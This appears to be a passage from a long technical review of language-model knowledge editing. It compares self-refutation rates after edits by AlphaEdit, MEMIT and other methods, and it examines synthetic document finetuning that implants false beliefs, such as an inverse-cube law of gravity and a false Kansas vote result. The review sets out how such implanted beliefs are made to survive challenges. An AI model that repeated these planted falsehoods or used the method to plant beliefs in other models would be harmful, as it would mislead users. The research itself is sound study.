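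Researchers tested nine editing methods on two models, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. When they used AlphaEdit to edit CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and 73.1% of prompts ending in "not". With MEMIT, the rates were 98.2% and 69.4%.

These numbers have a gap much like the one in the doubt test, because Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models complete the negated prompts. Many completions of "is not" are reasonable, and "English" is a fairly natural completion of a sentence about what a French actress's mother tongue is not. Language models can also handle negation poorly before editing, as Hase and colleagues' small model did. Some of the 73.1% might therefore have been present before editing.

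A reversed version of the test avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues edited the model with statements such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, then asked in the ordinary way what it is. The model should have kept answering "French". In 83.0% of cases, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the answer that the edit had denied. An unedited model would rarely say that a French actress's mother tongue is English, so the edit must have caused most of these errors.

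The failure is less uniform than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On WikiData-style false facts from the Wiki-CounterFact benchmark, AlphaEdit gave the new answer after "not" only 4.2% of the time on Llama, and no method exceeded 8.2%. Edits also succeeded less often there, with AlphaEdit succeeding on 65.4% of ordinary prompts, but that difference is too small to explain the fall from 73.1% to 4.2%, and the cause is unclear. Even on this dataset, after an edit that denied the new answer, AlphaEdit's model still asserted it 36.2% of the time.

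Liu and colleagues also turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. A model contradicts itself if it completes a sentence with "English" and then calls the completed sentence false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer for 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but called the matching statement true in only 37.3% of cases. The gap was narrower on Llama, at 98.2% against 64.6%.

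The true-or-false scores are probably somewhat too low. Liu and colleagues excluded facts that the model called true both before and after the edit, because those answers were not evidence that the edit had worked. But they counted facts that it called true before and false after as failures, so facts the model already accepted could only lower the score. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 56 points, though it makes the exact size uncertain.

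A strong tie between subject and new answer could even help produce self-refutation. If an edited model begins a correction with "However, the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", the tie makes it quite likely to write "English" next and so deny its own answer. This is a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues did not look at corrections of this kind.

### Counting self-refutations directly

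Almost all of these scores are based on a short answer. In the automatic tests by Ma and colleagues, for instance, the program checked only the first sentence for the new answer, so it would have missed a denial in the second. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) had already proposed testing longer text. In its tests, edited models wrote whole passages, and human raters judged, among other things, whether the passages contradicted themselves or each other. But a general rating of consistency doesn't distinguish a denial of the new answer from any other contradiction.

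Li and colleagues designed their self-refutation rate to count only that denial. They asked each edited model about every new fact in two ways. The first was a direct question followed by "Let's think step by step". The second was a two-answer probe, which offered the old and new answers as options A and B and asked the model to choose one and describe the subject. Language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so Li and colleagues wrote several versions of each probe, swapping the order of the options and of the two instructions.

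Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each response separately. It recorded whether the response asserted the new answer, whether it negated that answer with words such as "is not" or "incorrect", and whether it ended on that answer. Requiring an explicit negation makes the count conservative in one respect. A response that says Australia, discusses English villages and concludes with England would contradict itself, but the judge would probably not count it without a word like "incorrect".

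Li and colleagues report no comparison between this judge and human readers. The earlier halfback response shows why one would be useful, since it names association football, rejects that answer and then partly takes back the rejection. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* includes a check that could serve as a model. Members of the team read 200 responses and found that their judge, GPT-4.1, agreed closely with them. However, they were scoring how well responses matched an edited opinion, which may be easier than spotting a retraction.

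To calculate the self-refutation rate, Li and colleagues first discard every update that the model fails to state when asked directly. They count a remaining update as self-refuting if at least one response to either kind of question about it is a self-refutation. The rate is the share of remaining updates that are self-refuting.

The table gives the rates for false facts from MQuAKE. The column labels refer to the multi-hop questions in which the facts appear, but the test covers one fact at a time, so the four-step facts aren't necessarily harder to state.

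| Editing method | LLaMA-3.1-8B: facts from 2-, 3- and 4-step questions | Qwen-2.5-7B: facts from 2-, 3- and 4-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3%, 45.1%, 57.6% | 29.2%, 33.8%, 42.0% |
| MEMIT | 24.2%, 25.9%, 40.8% | 29.4%, 26.6%, 33.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4%, 30.6%, 37.9% | 30.8%, 36.4%, 44.7% |
| EMMET | 22.9%, 39.2%, 41.9% | 25.9%, 42.0%, 37.7% |
| WISE | 19.3%, 20.0%, 30.8% | 74.5%, 84.8%, 50.0% |
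| CaKE | 14.3%, 15.0%, 13.9% | 28.6%, 45.1%, 32.1% |

EMMET is another locate-then-edit method, closely related to ROME and MEMIT. WISE stores new facts in a separate memory and routes questions to it. Most rates fall between 20% and 45%, and no method does well on both models. CaKE has the lowest rates on LLaMA but reaches 45.1% on Qwen.

Li and colleagues write that the rates for the standard methods peak at 57.6%, for AdaLoRA on LLaMA, but their table has higher values, all for WISE on Qwen, up to 84.8%. One of their transcripts suggests why that combination stands out. The update changed Israel's head of state from Reuven Rivlin to Isaac Herzog, who did replace him in 2021. The WISE model kept repeating Herzog's name, apologised for the repetition, chose him as the correct answer, said that he was president and not head of state (Israel's president is its head of state), and ended with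 Rivlin. The response meets the definition of self-refutation, but the model could barely write a sentence about Herzog. An average that included WISE on Qwen would mix this kind of breakdown with cleaner reversals like the one in the cricket example.

Self-contradiction rates were mostly lower for real changes of office. They ranged from 4.2% (EMMET) to 17.2% (AdaLoRA) on LLaMA, and from 9.2% (MEMIT) to 33.7% (WISE) on Qwen. The models had probably partly learned many of these answers before editing, and Li and colleagues take the remaining contradictions as a sign that editing can do harm even then. This is plausible for Qwen edited with AlphaEdit, which contradicted itself on about 30% of the updates and answered fewer multi-hop questions correctly than the unedited model. Testing with facts that changed after the models' training data ended would better show what happens with real news.

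These rates depend partly on the two-answer probe. In a first round of tests on LLaMA, direct questions alone gave rates of 4.1% to 29.3%, depending on the method. Including the probes raised the highest rate to 47.3%. Li and colleagues describe the probe as a stress test and say they aren't claiming that edits fail in every simple setting. The lower range is the better guide to what happens when someone just asks where cricket comes from, because that is closer to the direct question, while asking "Wasn't it England?" is closer to the probe.

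The table gives no rates for the unedited models, since they have no new answer to refute. Asking them the same questions about the old answer would have shown how often they said England, denied it and ended with something else. If a small model does this with 5% of the facts it has always known, a 25% rate after editing may be only partly due to the edit.

### From single responses to whole updates

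The rule that one bad response marks the whole update has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose each response to questions about an update has a probability r of refuting itself, and the responses are independent. With n responses, the probability that at least one is a self-refutation is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a model contradicts itself in 5% of responses (r = 0.05), its self-refutation rate over eight responses would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, which is in the middle of the range that Li and colleagues found. They don't state how many responses each update received, so eight is only an illustration. With four responses the same model would score 19%, and with sixteen it would score 56%.

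Real responses about the same fact are not independent. A model with a very strong prior for England may deny Australia in every response, yet never deny another fact it was trained on. In the extreme case, where each update either always fails or never does, a rate of 34% means that 34% of responses are self-refutations. The published rates are compatible with anything between this extreme and full independence, so a user who asks one question could see a contradiction anywhere from one time in twenty to one time in three.

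The rule also complicates the comparison between direct questions and the combined test. The two-answer probes add responses, and each one is another chance for the update to be marked. The combined rate therefore couldn't have been lower than the rate for direct questions, whether or not the probes were harder. Li and colleagues plot the probes separately and find higher rates for them than for direct questions, so the extra responses don't explain all of the increase. Reporting the share of responses that failed alongside the share of updates would have shown how much they do explain.

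The strict rule is still defensible. A person who says that cricket is Australian seven times and denies it the eighth doesn't have a settled belief, and a test of whether an update has been absorbed should detect that. The rule also treats all methods alike as long as they are tested on the same prompts. But its results can't be compared with the 38% of conversations in the study by Ma and colleagues, or with any rate per response.

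Discarding updates that the model never learned also makes methods hard to compare, because each is scored on a different set of facts. If one method teaches a model to state 90 of 100 new facts and the model contradicts itself on 27 of them, the rate is 30%. If another method teaches it only 20, perhaps those where the prior was weakest, and it contradicts itself on 2, the rate is 10%. The second model looks three times as consistent, but it states only 18 of the new facts without contradicting itself, compared with 63 for the first.

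Li and colleagues provide a real example in a test that removed parts of CODE, their training method, to see which ones matter. Without CODE's first stage, the LLaMA model had a self-refutation rate of 0.9%, the lowest in that comparison and well below the 6.5% of the complete method. But it correctly stated the facts needed along a two-step chain of reasoning only 10.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the complete method and 20.3% for the unedited model, so by that measure the update failed and made the model worse.

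If 0.9% is a plain fraction, the model must have stated the new answer to at least 106 updates when asked directly, so the low rate can't be explained by only a handful of facts surviving. The model almost never retracted these answers or used them in reasoning. The damaged model may have given short answers and stopped, leaving no room for a retraction. Qwen, trained with the same stage missing, also reasoned badly, with 26.1% of its reasoning chains correct, but it refuted itself on 45.4% of the updates.

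## The forced-answer experiment and what it proves

Editing can damage a model, as it did the WISE model that could barely write a sentence about Isaac Herzog, and such damage might explain many other self-refutations. Li and colleagues considered a different explanation, that a model will deny any new fact inserted without changing the facts around it. To tell these explanations apart, they inserted the new answer without editing the model.

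They gave a model with its original weights the same direct questions and two-answer probes that the edited models had received. They began each of its responses with the sentence "The answer is [new answer]." and let the model continue freely. In the earlier formula for a response, this sets the probability of the new answer to 1 and leaves every later factor unchanged. The same judge checked the responses for self-refutations.

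Undamaged Qwen-2.5-7B refuted its own opening sentence on 95.6% of the updates. If damage were the cause of self-contradiction, it should have supported that sentence. LLaMA's rate was lower. Versions of Qwen edited with AdaLoRA, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, EMMET and CaKE refuted themselves on between 26% and 31% of false facts from two-step questions.

In one transcript, the forced opening named James Henry Breasted as the founder of Singularity University. The model called this "not entirely accurate", identified Breasted as an Egyptologist, and credited Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil instead. In another, the opening described the American actress Kelly McGillis as a citizen of Austria. The model rejected that too, but it defended the correct old answer partly with invented evidence, claiming that she was born in New York City in 1951. McGillis was born in California in 1957.

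Li and colleagues conclude that self-refutation is an inherent flaw of overwriting isolated facts, and that better editing algorithms can do little about it. The experiment supports part of this by showing that a model can refute itself with no damage to its weights. But it doesn't rule out that damage contributes when edited models refute themselves, and the rest of the conclusion depends on whether forcing an answer is a good stand-in for editing the model.

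### An accurate model should correct a false opening

The unedited Qwen still has everything it learned about Singularity University, so when its response begins with a false statement, the most useful continuation is a correction. Li and colleagues expected an intact model to continue with "coherent, supportive reasoning", but that would mean defending a falsehood it had the knowledge to reject. On this reading, 95.6% is close to a perfect score for error correction.

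Other research shows that small models are usually much worse at this. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, forced unedited models to begin with trivially wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and counted how often they went on to reach the right one. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, had models continue from their own wrong answers, using only cases where the model's replies to separate questions contradicted those answers. Some questions asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, and others for a child of a named parent. They also tested correct answers.

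| What the model continued from | Qwen-2.5-7B took it back | Llama-3.1-8B took it back |
|---|---|---|
| Trivially wrong answer (Tsui) | 56% | 14% |
| Wrong person for a profession and birthplace (Yang and Jia) | 11% | 26% |
| Wrong child of a named parent (Yang and Jia) | 3% | 15% |
| Right person for a profession and birthplace (Yang and Jia) | 1.5% | 3% |

The last row is calculated from the precision and recall that Yang and Jia report. The first row counts responses that reached the right answer, while the others count any acknowledgement that the answer was wrong.

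These rates are so far below 95.6% that the old fact's presence in the weights can't be the whole explanation. One reason for the gap is that a single bad response counts against the whole update. To illustrate again, if each update had eight independent responses, a model that denied the forced answer 32% of the time would reach 95.6%.

The wrong answers also differed in plausibility. The models in Yang and Jia's experiment had generated their own, so those answers were at least plausible to them, whereas Breasted died in 1935, decades before Singularity University existed. Li and colleagues' prompts also encourage long responses, and their two-answer probes name the old answer as well as the new one.

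Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model reverses a wrong answer. Llama took back 26% of its wrong answers when told to "name" a person, 46% when the request began "Can you name", and 6% when it ended "Just name one". When Yang and Jia added "is" after the answer, which stopped the model from ending its response there, the share taken back rose from 26% to 57%. When Tsui added "However" after the wrong answer, the average share of responses that reached the right answer rose from 50% to 90% across 14 models. Both forced-answer transcripts above have "However" right after the opening, so a reversal was probably very likely by that point.

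### How a forced answer differs from an edited one

Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that their experiment leaves the old fact in place. They reply that editing mostly leaves it in place too, since it targets little beyond the answer. They regard a forced opening as an ideal version of what an edit achieves. To support this, they cite negation tests by Liu and colleagues, which suggest that an edit may be only a shortcut from the subject to the new answer.

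The reply is reasonable about the old fact, because a shortcut can easily coexist with it. But the shortcut makes an edited model different from a forced one. The locate-then-edit methods that Liu and colleagues tested change what a layer computes when it processes the last token of the subject's name. If the model writes "cricket" again in its second sentence, the edited layer can push the text towards Australia again. A forced model has no such push, since nothing in its weights connects cricket's origin with Australia. So even a shallow edit can affect the text after the answer, and the evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests that the push is strong.

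The gap between 95.6% and roughly 30% may be a sign of this effect. If edits changed only the answer, edited models should deny it about as often as the forced model did. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because an edited model can revert without contradicting itself. Given a choice between England and Australia, it may pick England, which the judge doesn't count as a contradiction. The forced model has already said Australia, so it can return to England only by contradicting its opening. The rates also cover different updates. The forced model has to state every update, but an edited model's rate leaves out those it can't state when asked directly, which probably have the strongest priors.

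The position of the forced text also affects how a model departs from it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes silent drift, where the model writes its natural answer without comment, from an abrupt "wait" and from an explicit correction. When the forced text was in the response the model was still writing, the model tended to reverse itself with phrases such as "actually" or "on reflection". Silent drift was more common when the text was in an earlier turn of the conversation. Li and colleagues put the forced text in the response being written and count only explicit denials, so their design favours the kind of reversal they were looking for.

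An edit also changes the computation that produces the answer, starting when the model reads the question about cricket. A forced answer is inserted without that computation. Experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that this can matter. Researchers forced an unlikely word into a response by Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, and by default the model called the word an accident. When they also added a pattern of activity representing that word to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect.

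*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a related result. Whether a model identified text as forced depended on how well the text matched activations stored while the model read the user's prompt. Replacing those activations with ones from a prompt that fitted the forced text made the model less likely to notice that the text was forced. Both experiments concern what models report about their own text, not whether they deny a fact. They still give a reason to expect that a model would be less likely to reject an answer prepared by its edited weights than one inserted from outside.

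Yang and Jia's evidence bears more directly on denial. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on unrelated questions. The probe's score just after an answer was a better predictor of whether the model would take the answer back than of whether the answer was correct. Shifting the activations at that point towards "wrong" made the models take back more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, while shifting them towards "right" made the models take back almost none. The same shifts worked after fine-tuning. If an edit moves the activations just after "Australia" some way towards "right", the edited model should deny that answer less often than the forced model does, even if its weights still contain every old fact about cricket.

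In their fuller discussion of the experiment, Li and colleagues say it shows that making a model state a new fact is not enough for the model to absorb it, but doesn't definitively invalidate every method of editing weights. The experiment supports this limited claim well, since it clearly shows that old knowledge can override an answer the model has already given. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens once training has changed the weights.

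### Adding a story to the prompt

In the second half of the experiment, Li and colleagues forced the same openings as before but added a causal narrative to the prompt, a short text explaining how the new answer replaced the old one. Qwen's self-refutation rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. The narratives also brought the edited models' rates close to zero.

A program first collected background on the subject and the new answer from Wikidata, filtering out irrelevant details. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, then used this material to write a news article. It was instructed to invent a plausible cause for the change, present the new answer as the only true one, introduce the subject clearly, and write naturally. A language model acting as a verifier had to accept the new answer as absolute truth and check that the article asserted it, called the old answer incorrect or outdated, gave a coherent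 cause, and did not confuse the two answers. If the article failed any of these checks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote another.

In the article for the update that credits *The Unforgettable Fire* to ABBA, an archivist finds the original tapes among the possessions of ABBA's late sound engineer, and the tapes prove that ABBA made the album first and U2 later re-recorded it. In the article about halfbacks, a football museum traces the position to nineteenth-century association football and issues a correction.

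Li and colleagues argue that such stories work because people absorb new facts by changing their picture of what causes what. Their main example is a diplomatic agreement under which the Eiffel Tower is taken apart and moved to Rome, so the old answer remains true of the past. In the ABBA and halfback articles, the old answer was always a mistake and the only new event is the discovery of that mistake, which makes them revisions rather than updates in the terms used earlier. Either kind of story might help a model, but a story about a discovery gives the model new evidence about the same world, so its success wouldn't show that the model needs an account of how the world changed.

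It's also unclear whether the cause helped reduce the denials. The comparison is between a news article and no article. The article adds a cause, but it also adds several hundred words of text, states the new answer, presents it as news, and rejects the old answer outright. Any of these could have reduced the denials. The rejection is an especially strong candidate, because a self-refuting model usually returns to the old answer.

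A simpler possible explanation is that the model complies with the text while its stored knowledge about U2 stays the same. Chat models learn to answer questions from documents that users give them. With the ABBA article in the prompt, "The answer is ABBA" correctly answers a reading question, so the model has nothing to correct. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect compliance. It trained models to treat facts listed in the prompt as true, which worked better than prompting the original model. Even so, these models gave way to objections in conversation more easily than models trained on synthetic documents. Li and colleagues did not challenge their models after showing them the narratives, so the 6.6% doesn't distinguish belief from compliance.

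### Controls that would settle it

The most direct test of the causal explanation would be an article of the same length that states the new answer and rejects the old one, but gives no cause. If the self-refutation rate stayed near 6.6%, the cause would be unnecessary. A second article could give the cause without explicitly calling the old answer wrong, and a third could contain only background on the subject, to measure the effect of a longer prompt. Li and colleagues report none of these tests. Their nearest comparison comes from training, where Qwen's rate was 5.8% with narratives and 54.4% without them. But that comparison also removes the whole article, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cause.

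To separate belief from compliance, a researcher could tell the model that the article is fiction and ask about the real world, or object to its answer over several turns. A model that followed the article only because it was in the prompt should return to U2 fairly easily. The researcher would also have to run the same test with the article that gives no cause, because a causal story might make a model more compliant without changing what it believes.

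Forcing the model to start with the true answer would show how many denials come from the forced opening and the probes themselves. The model would begin "The answer is England" and continue under the same prompts, including the ones that offer Australia as an alternative. Li and colleagues don't report this test. The closest evidence is from Yang and Jia, who found that Qwen took back only 8 of 536 correct answers, including some that the researchers had supplied. This makes it unlikely that models deny whatever appears at the start of their response. But Yang and Jia's questions didn't offer a competing answer or ask the model to describe the subject first.

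The most important missing control for the claim about editing is a forced answer in an edited model. A researcher would force the Qwen model edited with AlphaEdit to begin "The answer is Australia" and compare it with the unedited model on the same updates. Both models would then state the new answer every time, so silent reversion and the exclusion of unlearned updates could no longer affect the comparison. A self-contradiction rate near 95% would mean that the edit had changed little beyond the answer, as Li and colleagues argue. If the rate stayed near 30%, the edit must have changed what the model writes after the answer, and the forced-answer experiment would greatly overstate how strongly edited models resist a new fact. Li and colleagues had both the edited models and the forced openings, but they don't report combining them.

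## Which new facts are held and which are denied

The claim that James Henry Breasted founded Singularity University conflicts with many things a model has already learned, including Breasted's dates, his profession and what has been written about the real founders. A claim that Scotland has a new First Minister conflicts with only one fact, which changes every few years anyway. If earlier training makes a model return to its old answer, the effect should be stronger for Breasted than for the First Minister. Experiments that vary the fact can test this.

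### Twenty-four false facts in four grades

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts, graded them by how plausible they were likely to be to a model, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them one at a time.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing, because its training data ends earlier |
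| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that a careful reader could apply |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science, history or geography |

The grades are rough. The egregious facts include both the inverse-cube law and a made-up programming convention in which reviewers skip any code below a comment reading "ignore below", though a model has surely read far more text contradicting the law than text contradicting the convention. The after-cutoff facts are supposed to be false versions of real news stories, but at least two of those listed in the appendix describe events that happened: the detention of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025 and the attacks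 on Minnesota lawmakers that June. The appendix may list the true versions of these stories by mistake.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. This addresses one of the problems Hase and colleagues raised about bare edits, which don't specify what else would change. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for instance, the Earth's year might be a different length, or something might compensate and keep it the same, and the description can state which.

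Another language model then turned the description into 40,000 synthetic documents. It listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and revised them after a round of criticism. The documents for one fact were about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens in total, and cost roughly $80 to generate. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the model on them with a low-rank adapter, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. To stop the model from bringing up the new fact in unrelated conversations, they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a short tag, which they left out of the loss.

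AlphaEdit can't use documents like these, because it needs a subject, an old object and a new object. Slocum and colleagues therefore broke each description into single claims and had a language model rewrite each one in that form. But a short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and a sentence long enough to identify it blurs the internal representation that AlphaEdit uses to look up the subject. Adding more rewrites of each claim didn't reliably help. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is bad at teaching a story, which it wasn't designed to do, but it is weaker evidence about how AlphaEdit handles a simple swap such as England for Australia.

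### Using the fact in other tasks

A model that had only memorised an answer would be unlikely to use it in tasks where nobody asks for it. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three ways. For example, to test the false fact that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F), they gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.

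The SDF-trained models used the new facts in all three kinds of task, though less reliably in the practical tasks when the fact was egregious. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them. The SDF-trained models also gave the new answer when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all their training documents were in English.

In one example, the false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the SDF model recommended it, citing an invented researcher, an invented brain-scanning study and a hedge fund whose predictions had supposedly improved by 23%. The AlphaEdit model weighed up both options without mentioning any of this.

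The SDF model took all three pieces of evidence directly from the description of the false world, so its answer shows good recall in an unfamiliar setting more than new reasoning. The model taught the inverse-cube law showed better signs of reasoning, because it changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But some of the 40,000 documents about gravity may have discussed such planets.

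The scoring makes the results harder to compare across tests. Claude 4 Sonnet, another language model, judged whether each response fitted the false account or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues dropped the ambiguous responses. For questions about consequences, the judge's instructions count a response that mentions neither account as a sign that the model holds the true one. For estimates, they count such a response as ambiguous. A model that used the false account in 10 responses, the true one in 2, and neither in 88 would score 10% under the rule for consequences and 83% under the rule for estimates. A high score on the estimates therefore doesn't mean that the model used the false account often.

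### Telling the model that it is wrong

Slocum and colleagues also challenged the model about the new facts in three tests. In one, they told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text containing the new fact and asked what was false in it. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns.

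The SDF models kept most of the non-egregious facts through all of these challenges. The warning about false training lowered their belief only slightly. The models also kept these facts when the question came with up to ten distracting clauses, and when a wrong answer would have caused harm in the scenario. When challenged with a known fact that contradicted the new one, the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and continued to affirm the new fact.

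The false Kansas vote is one example. Voters in fact rejected the amendment by a wide margin, but the SDF model, even when warned about its training, answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". The AlphaEdit model gave the true result. Slocum and colleagues also showed the SDF model its own answer, told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The SDF model made a confused point about the timing of a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

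The model also kept to its story in the debate with Claude, but Claude was a weak opponent. Its main objection was that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law so quickly. A simple majority is enough to amend the Kansas constitution, so this objection didn't expose a contradiction. In the published excerpts, Claude never pointed out that voters had rejected the amendment. The debate shows that the model could defend its story against general suspicion, but not that it could defend it against someone who knew the result.

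None of these tests counts self-refutations. Under the judge's instructions for open questions, a response is ambiguous if it could fit either account, and Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous responses. A response that says the amendment passed and then that voters defeated it might well be discarded for this reason. A model could therefore score highly for belief and still contradict itself fairly often. To find out how often, someone would have to apply the self-refutation judge used by Li and colleagues to responses from the SDF models.

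The results may carry over to other models. Slocum and colleagues taught six of the facts to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger models held them at least as firmly as the smaller ones. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using synthetic conversations because OpenAI's service did not accept plain documents, and the largest of these models took up the false facts especially well. These results don't support the idea that larger models resist new facts because they know more. But only two of the six facts were egregious, the cake recipe and the programming convention, and neither contradicts as much established knowledge as a false law of physics.

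### The law of gravity that held in one task

The inverse-cube law was one of the facts that SDF failed to implant firmly. The documents taught that Isaac Newton published the law of gravitation as F = Gm₁m₂/r³, when the real law has r² in the denominator. The model used the cube when solving physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The difficulty with this fact is how much else depends on it. Newton himself checked the inverse-square law against the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is. Objects at the surface accelerate downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the two laws predict these accelerations for the Moon:

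inverse square: 9.8 / 60² ≈ 0.0027

inverse cube: 9.8 / 60³ ≈ 0.000045

The Moon's orbit shows that it accelerates toward the Earth at 0.0027 m/s². Under the inverse-cube law, the Earth's pull on the Moon would be 60 times weaker, and the Moon would take about seven months to complete an orbit at its present distance. The law would also change the tides, the lengths of the planets' years and the paths of satellites. A model's training data covers all of these, mostly in texts that don't mention Newton's formula, and training on 40,000 documents can't change everything the model learned from those texts.

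This may explain why the two tasks gave different results. A physics problem requires a formula, and the documents had given the same formula thousands of times. A request to find the error in a text may lead the model to compare the text with everything else it has learned about gravity, nearly all of which supports the inverse-square law.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the request. "What is false here?" implies that something is false, and an unusual exponent is the obvious candidate in a short text about gravity. A model might name it without otherwise rejecting it. Asking the same question about a text with the correct law would show how readily the model finds fault with facts it has always known. But the wording can't fully explain the denial, because the same request failed to elicit the true result of the Kansas vote.

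Another test supports the view that old knowledge overrides a new fact when the task draws on that knowledge. Slocum and colleagues gave models full descriptions of the false world and the real one side by side and asked which was more likely. The SDF models did not choose the false world at high rates for egregious facts, but they chose it much more often for more plausible ones.

The critique test also comes closest to self-refutation in this experiment. In the appendix version, the model answers a question in line with the new fact, then is given that answer, looks for errors in it and answers again. Belief in the egregious facts fell substantially in the second answer, and in some cases somewhat further when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model. The cricket model from the opening example did something similar without being asked when it followed its answer with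 "However" and a correction. If a model drifts from using a fact to checking it during a long response, it might switch from the new law to the old one. This is a guess, but the critique results make it reasonable, and it would explain why a model can pass a quiz and still contradict itself in an essay.

### How well the prior predicts success

The four grades record the researchers' view of what is plausible. Slocum and colleagues also measured the model's view before training. They asked the model to rate each false fact from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), and they recorded the probability it gave to the false option in two-choice questions. The ratings predicted rather poorly how firmly the model would hold a claim after SDF. The probabilities predicted this much better, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

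Part of this relationship is almost automatic, because the tests measure how often the trained model's answers agree with the false fact, and the untrained model's answers already agreed with some of these facts. Those facts would score well even if training had no effect. They were especially common among the after-cutoff facts, because the real events were surprising and the false versions often sounded more likely.

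Measuring the change in a claim's probability instead of its final level could reverse the result. Suppose training raises the probability of one claim from 2% to 80% and of another from 60% to 95%. The first claim, which had the lower prior, has changed more, but the model holds it less firmly. The final probability matters more for self-refutation, because an old answer that keeps some probability can reappear later in a response.

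The amount of training text needed also depended on the fact. With 500 documents, the model rarely came to believe a false fact. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for the more plausible facts it was high on simple questions by 10,000. Belief in egregious facts kept rising up to 40,000 documents. These facts also needed varied documents. When the researchers trained on 2,000 different documents repeated 20 times, instead of 40,000 different ones, belief in the "ignore below" convention dropped from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible facts hardly fell.

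A rational reader would also want more evidence for a less plausible claim, but not 40,000 documents that all came from one description.

The 24 facts can't show which feature of an implausible fact makes it hard to teach. The egregious facts are less likely to be true, but several are also general laws with many consequences, whereas the Kansas vote is a single event. The answers they replace may also appear far more often in the training data. A cleaner experiment would compare facts that differ in only one of these respects, such as equally improbable claims about a famous place and an obscure village.

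### False facts and real changes of office

Li and colleagues used the same editing methods on false facts and on real changes, mostly of political office, which allows a direct comparison of self-refutation rates. These are the figures for facts from two-step questions:

| Editing method | LLaMA-3.1-8B: false facts | LLaMA-3.1-8B: real changes | Qwen-2.5-7B: false facts | Qwen-2.5-7B: real changes |
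|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3% | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20.1% |
| MEMIT | 24.2% | 6.3% | 29.4% | 9.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4% | 5.4% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| EMMET | 22.9% | 4.2% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 9.5% | 74.5% | 33.7% |

Every method did better on the real changes, and on LLaMA the rates fell by 50% to 80%. This may be because models accept plausible updates more easily.

The models' earlier knowledge could explain just as much, because a model is unlikely to deny a change it had already learned. Before any editing, LLaMA correctly stated 73.5% of the facts needed for the two-step questions about real changes and 20.3% of those needed for the questions about false changes.

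A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose LLaMA never denied the real changes it already knew, and denied the others exactly as often as it denied false facts after a MEMIT edit. The expected rate would be

0.265 × 24.2% ≈ 6.4%

which is almost the same as the 6.3% that Li and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because the 73.5% also includes facts in the questions that no edit changed. Still, plausibility may have contributed nothing to the difference. Reporting the rate only for changes that the unedited model got wrong would help to settle the matter.

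AlphaEdit on Qwen doesn't fit either explanation, because its rate barely changed. Qwen's accuracy in stating the relevant facts fell from 73.5% before editing to 54.7% afterwards, so these contradictions probably come more from the damage done by the method than from the facts themselves.

The real changes are also few and similar. The benchmark contains at most 96 distinct ones, and many questions reuse them. One tested method has a self-refutation rate of 0.5%, which requires more than 180 cases, so some changes must have been counted more than once. A model's repeated denial of one change of prime minister could therefore affect the rate several times.

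### Famous facts are harder to change

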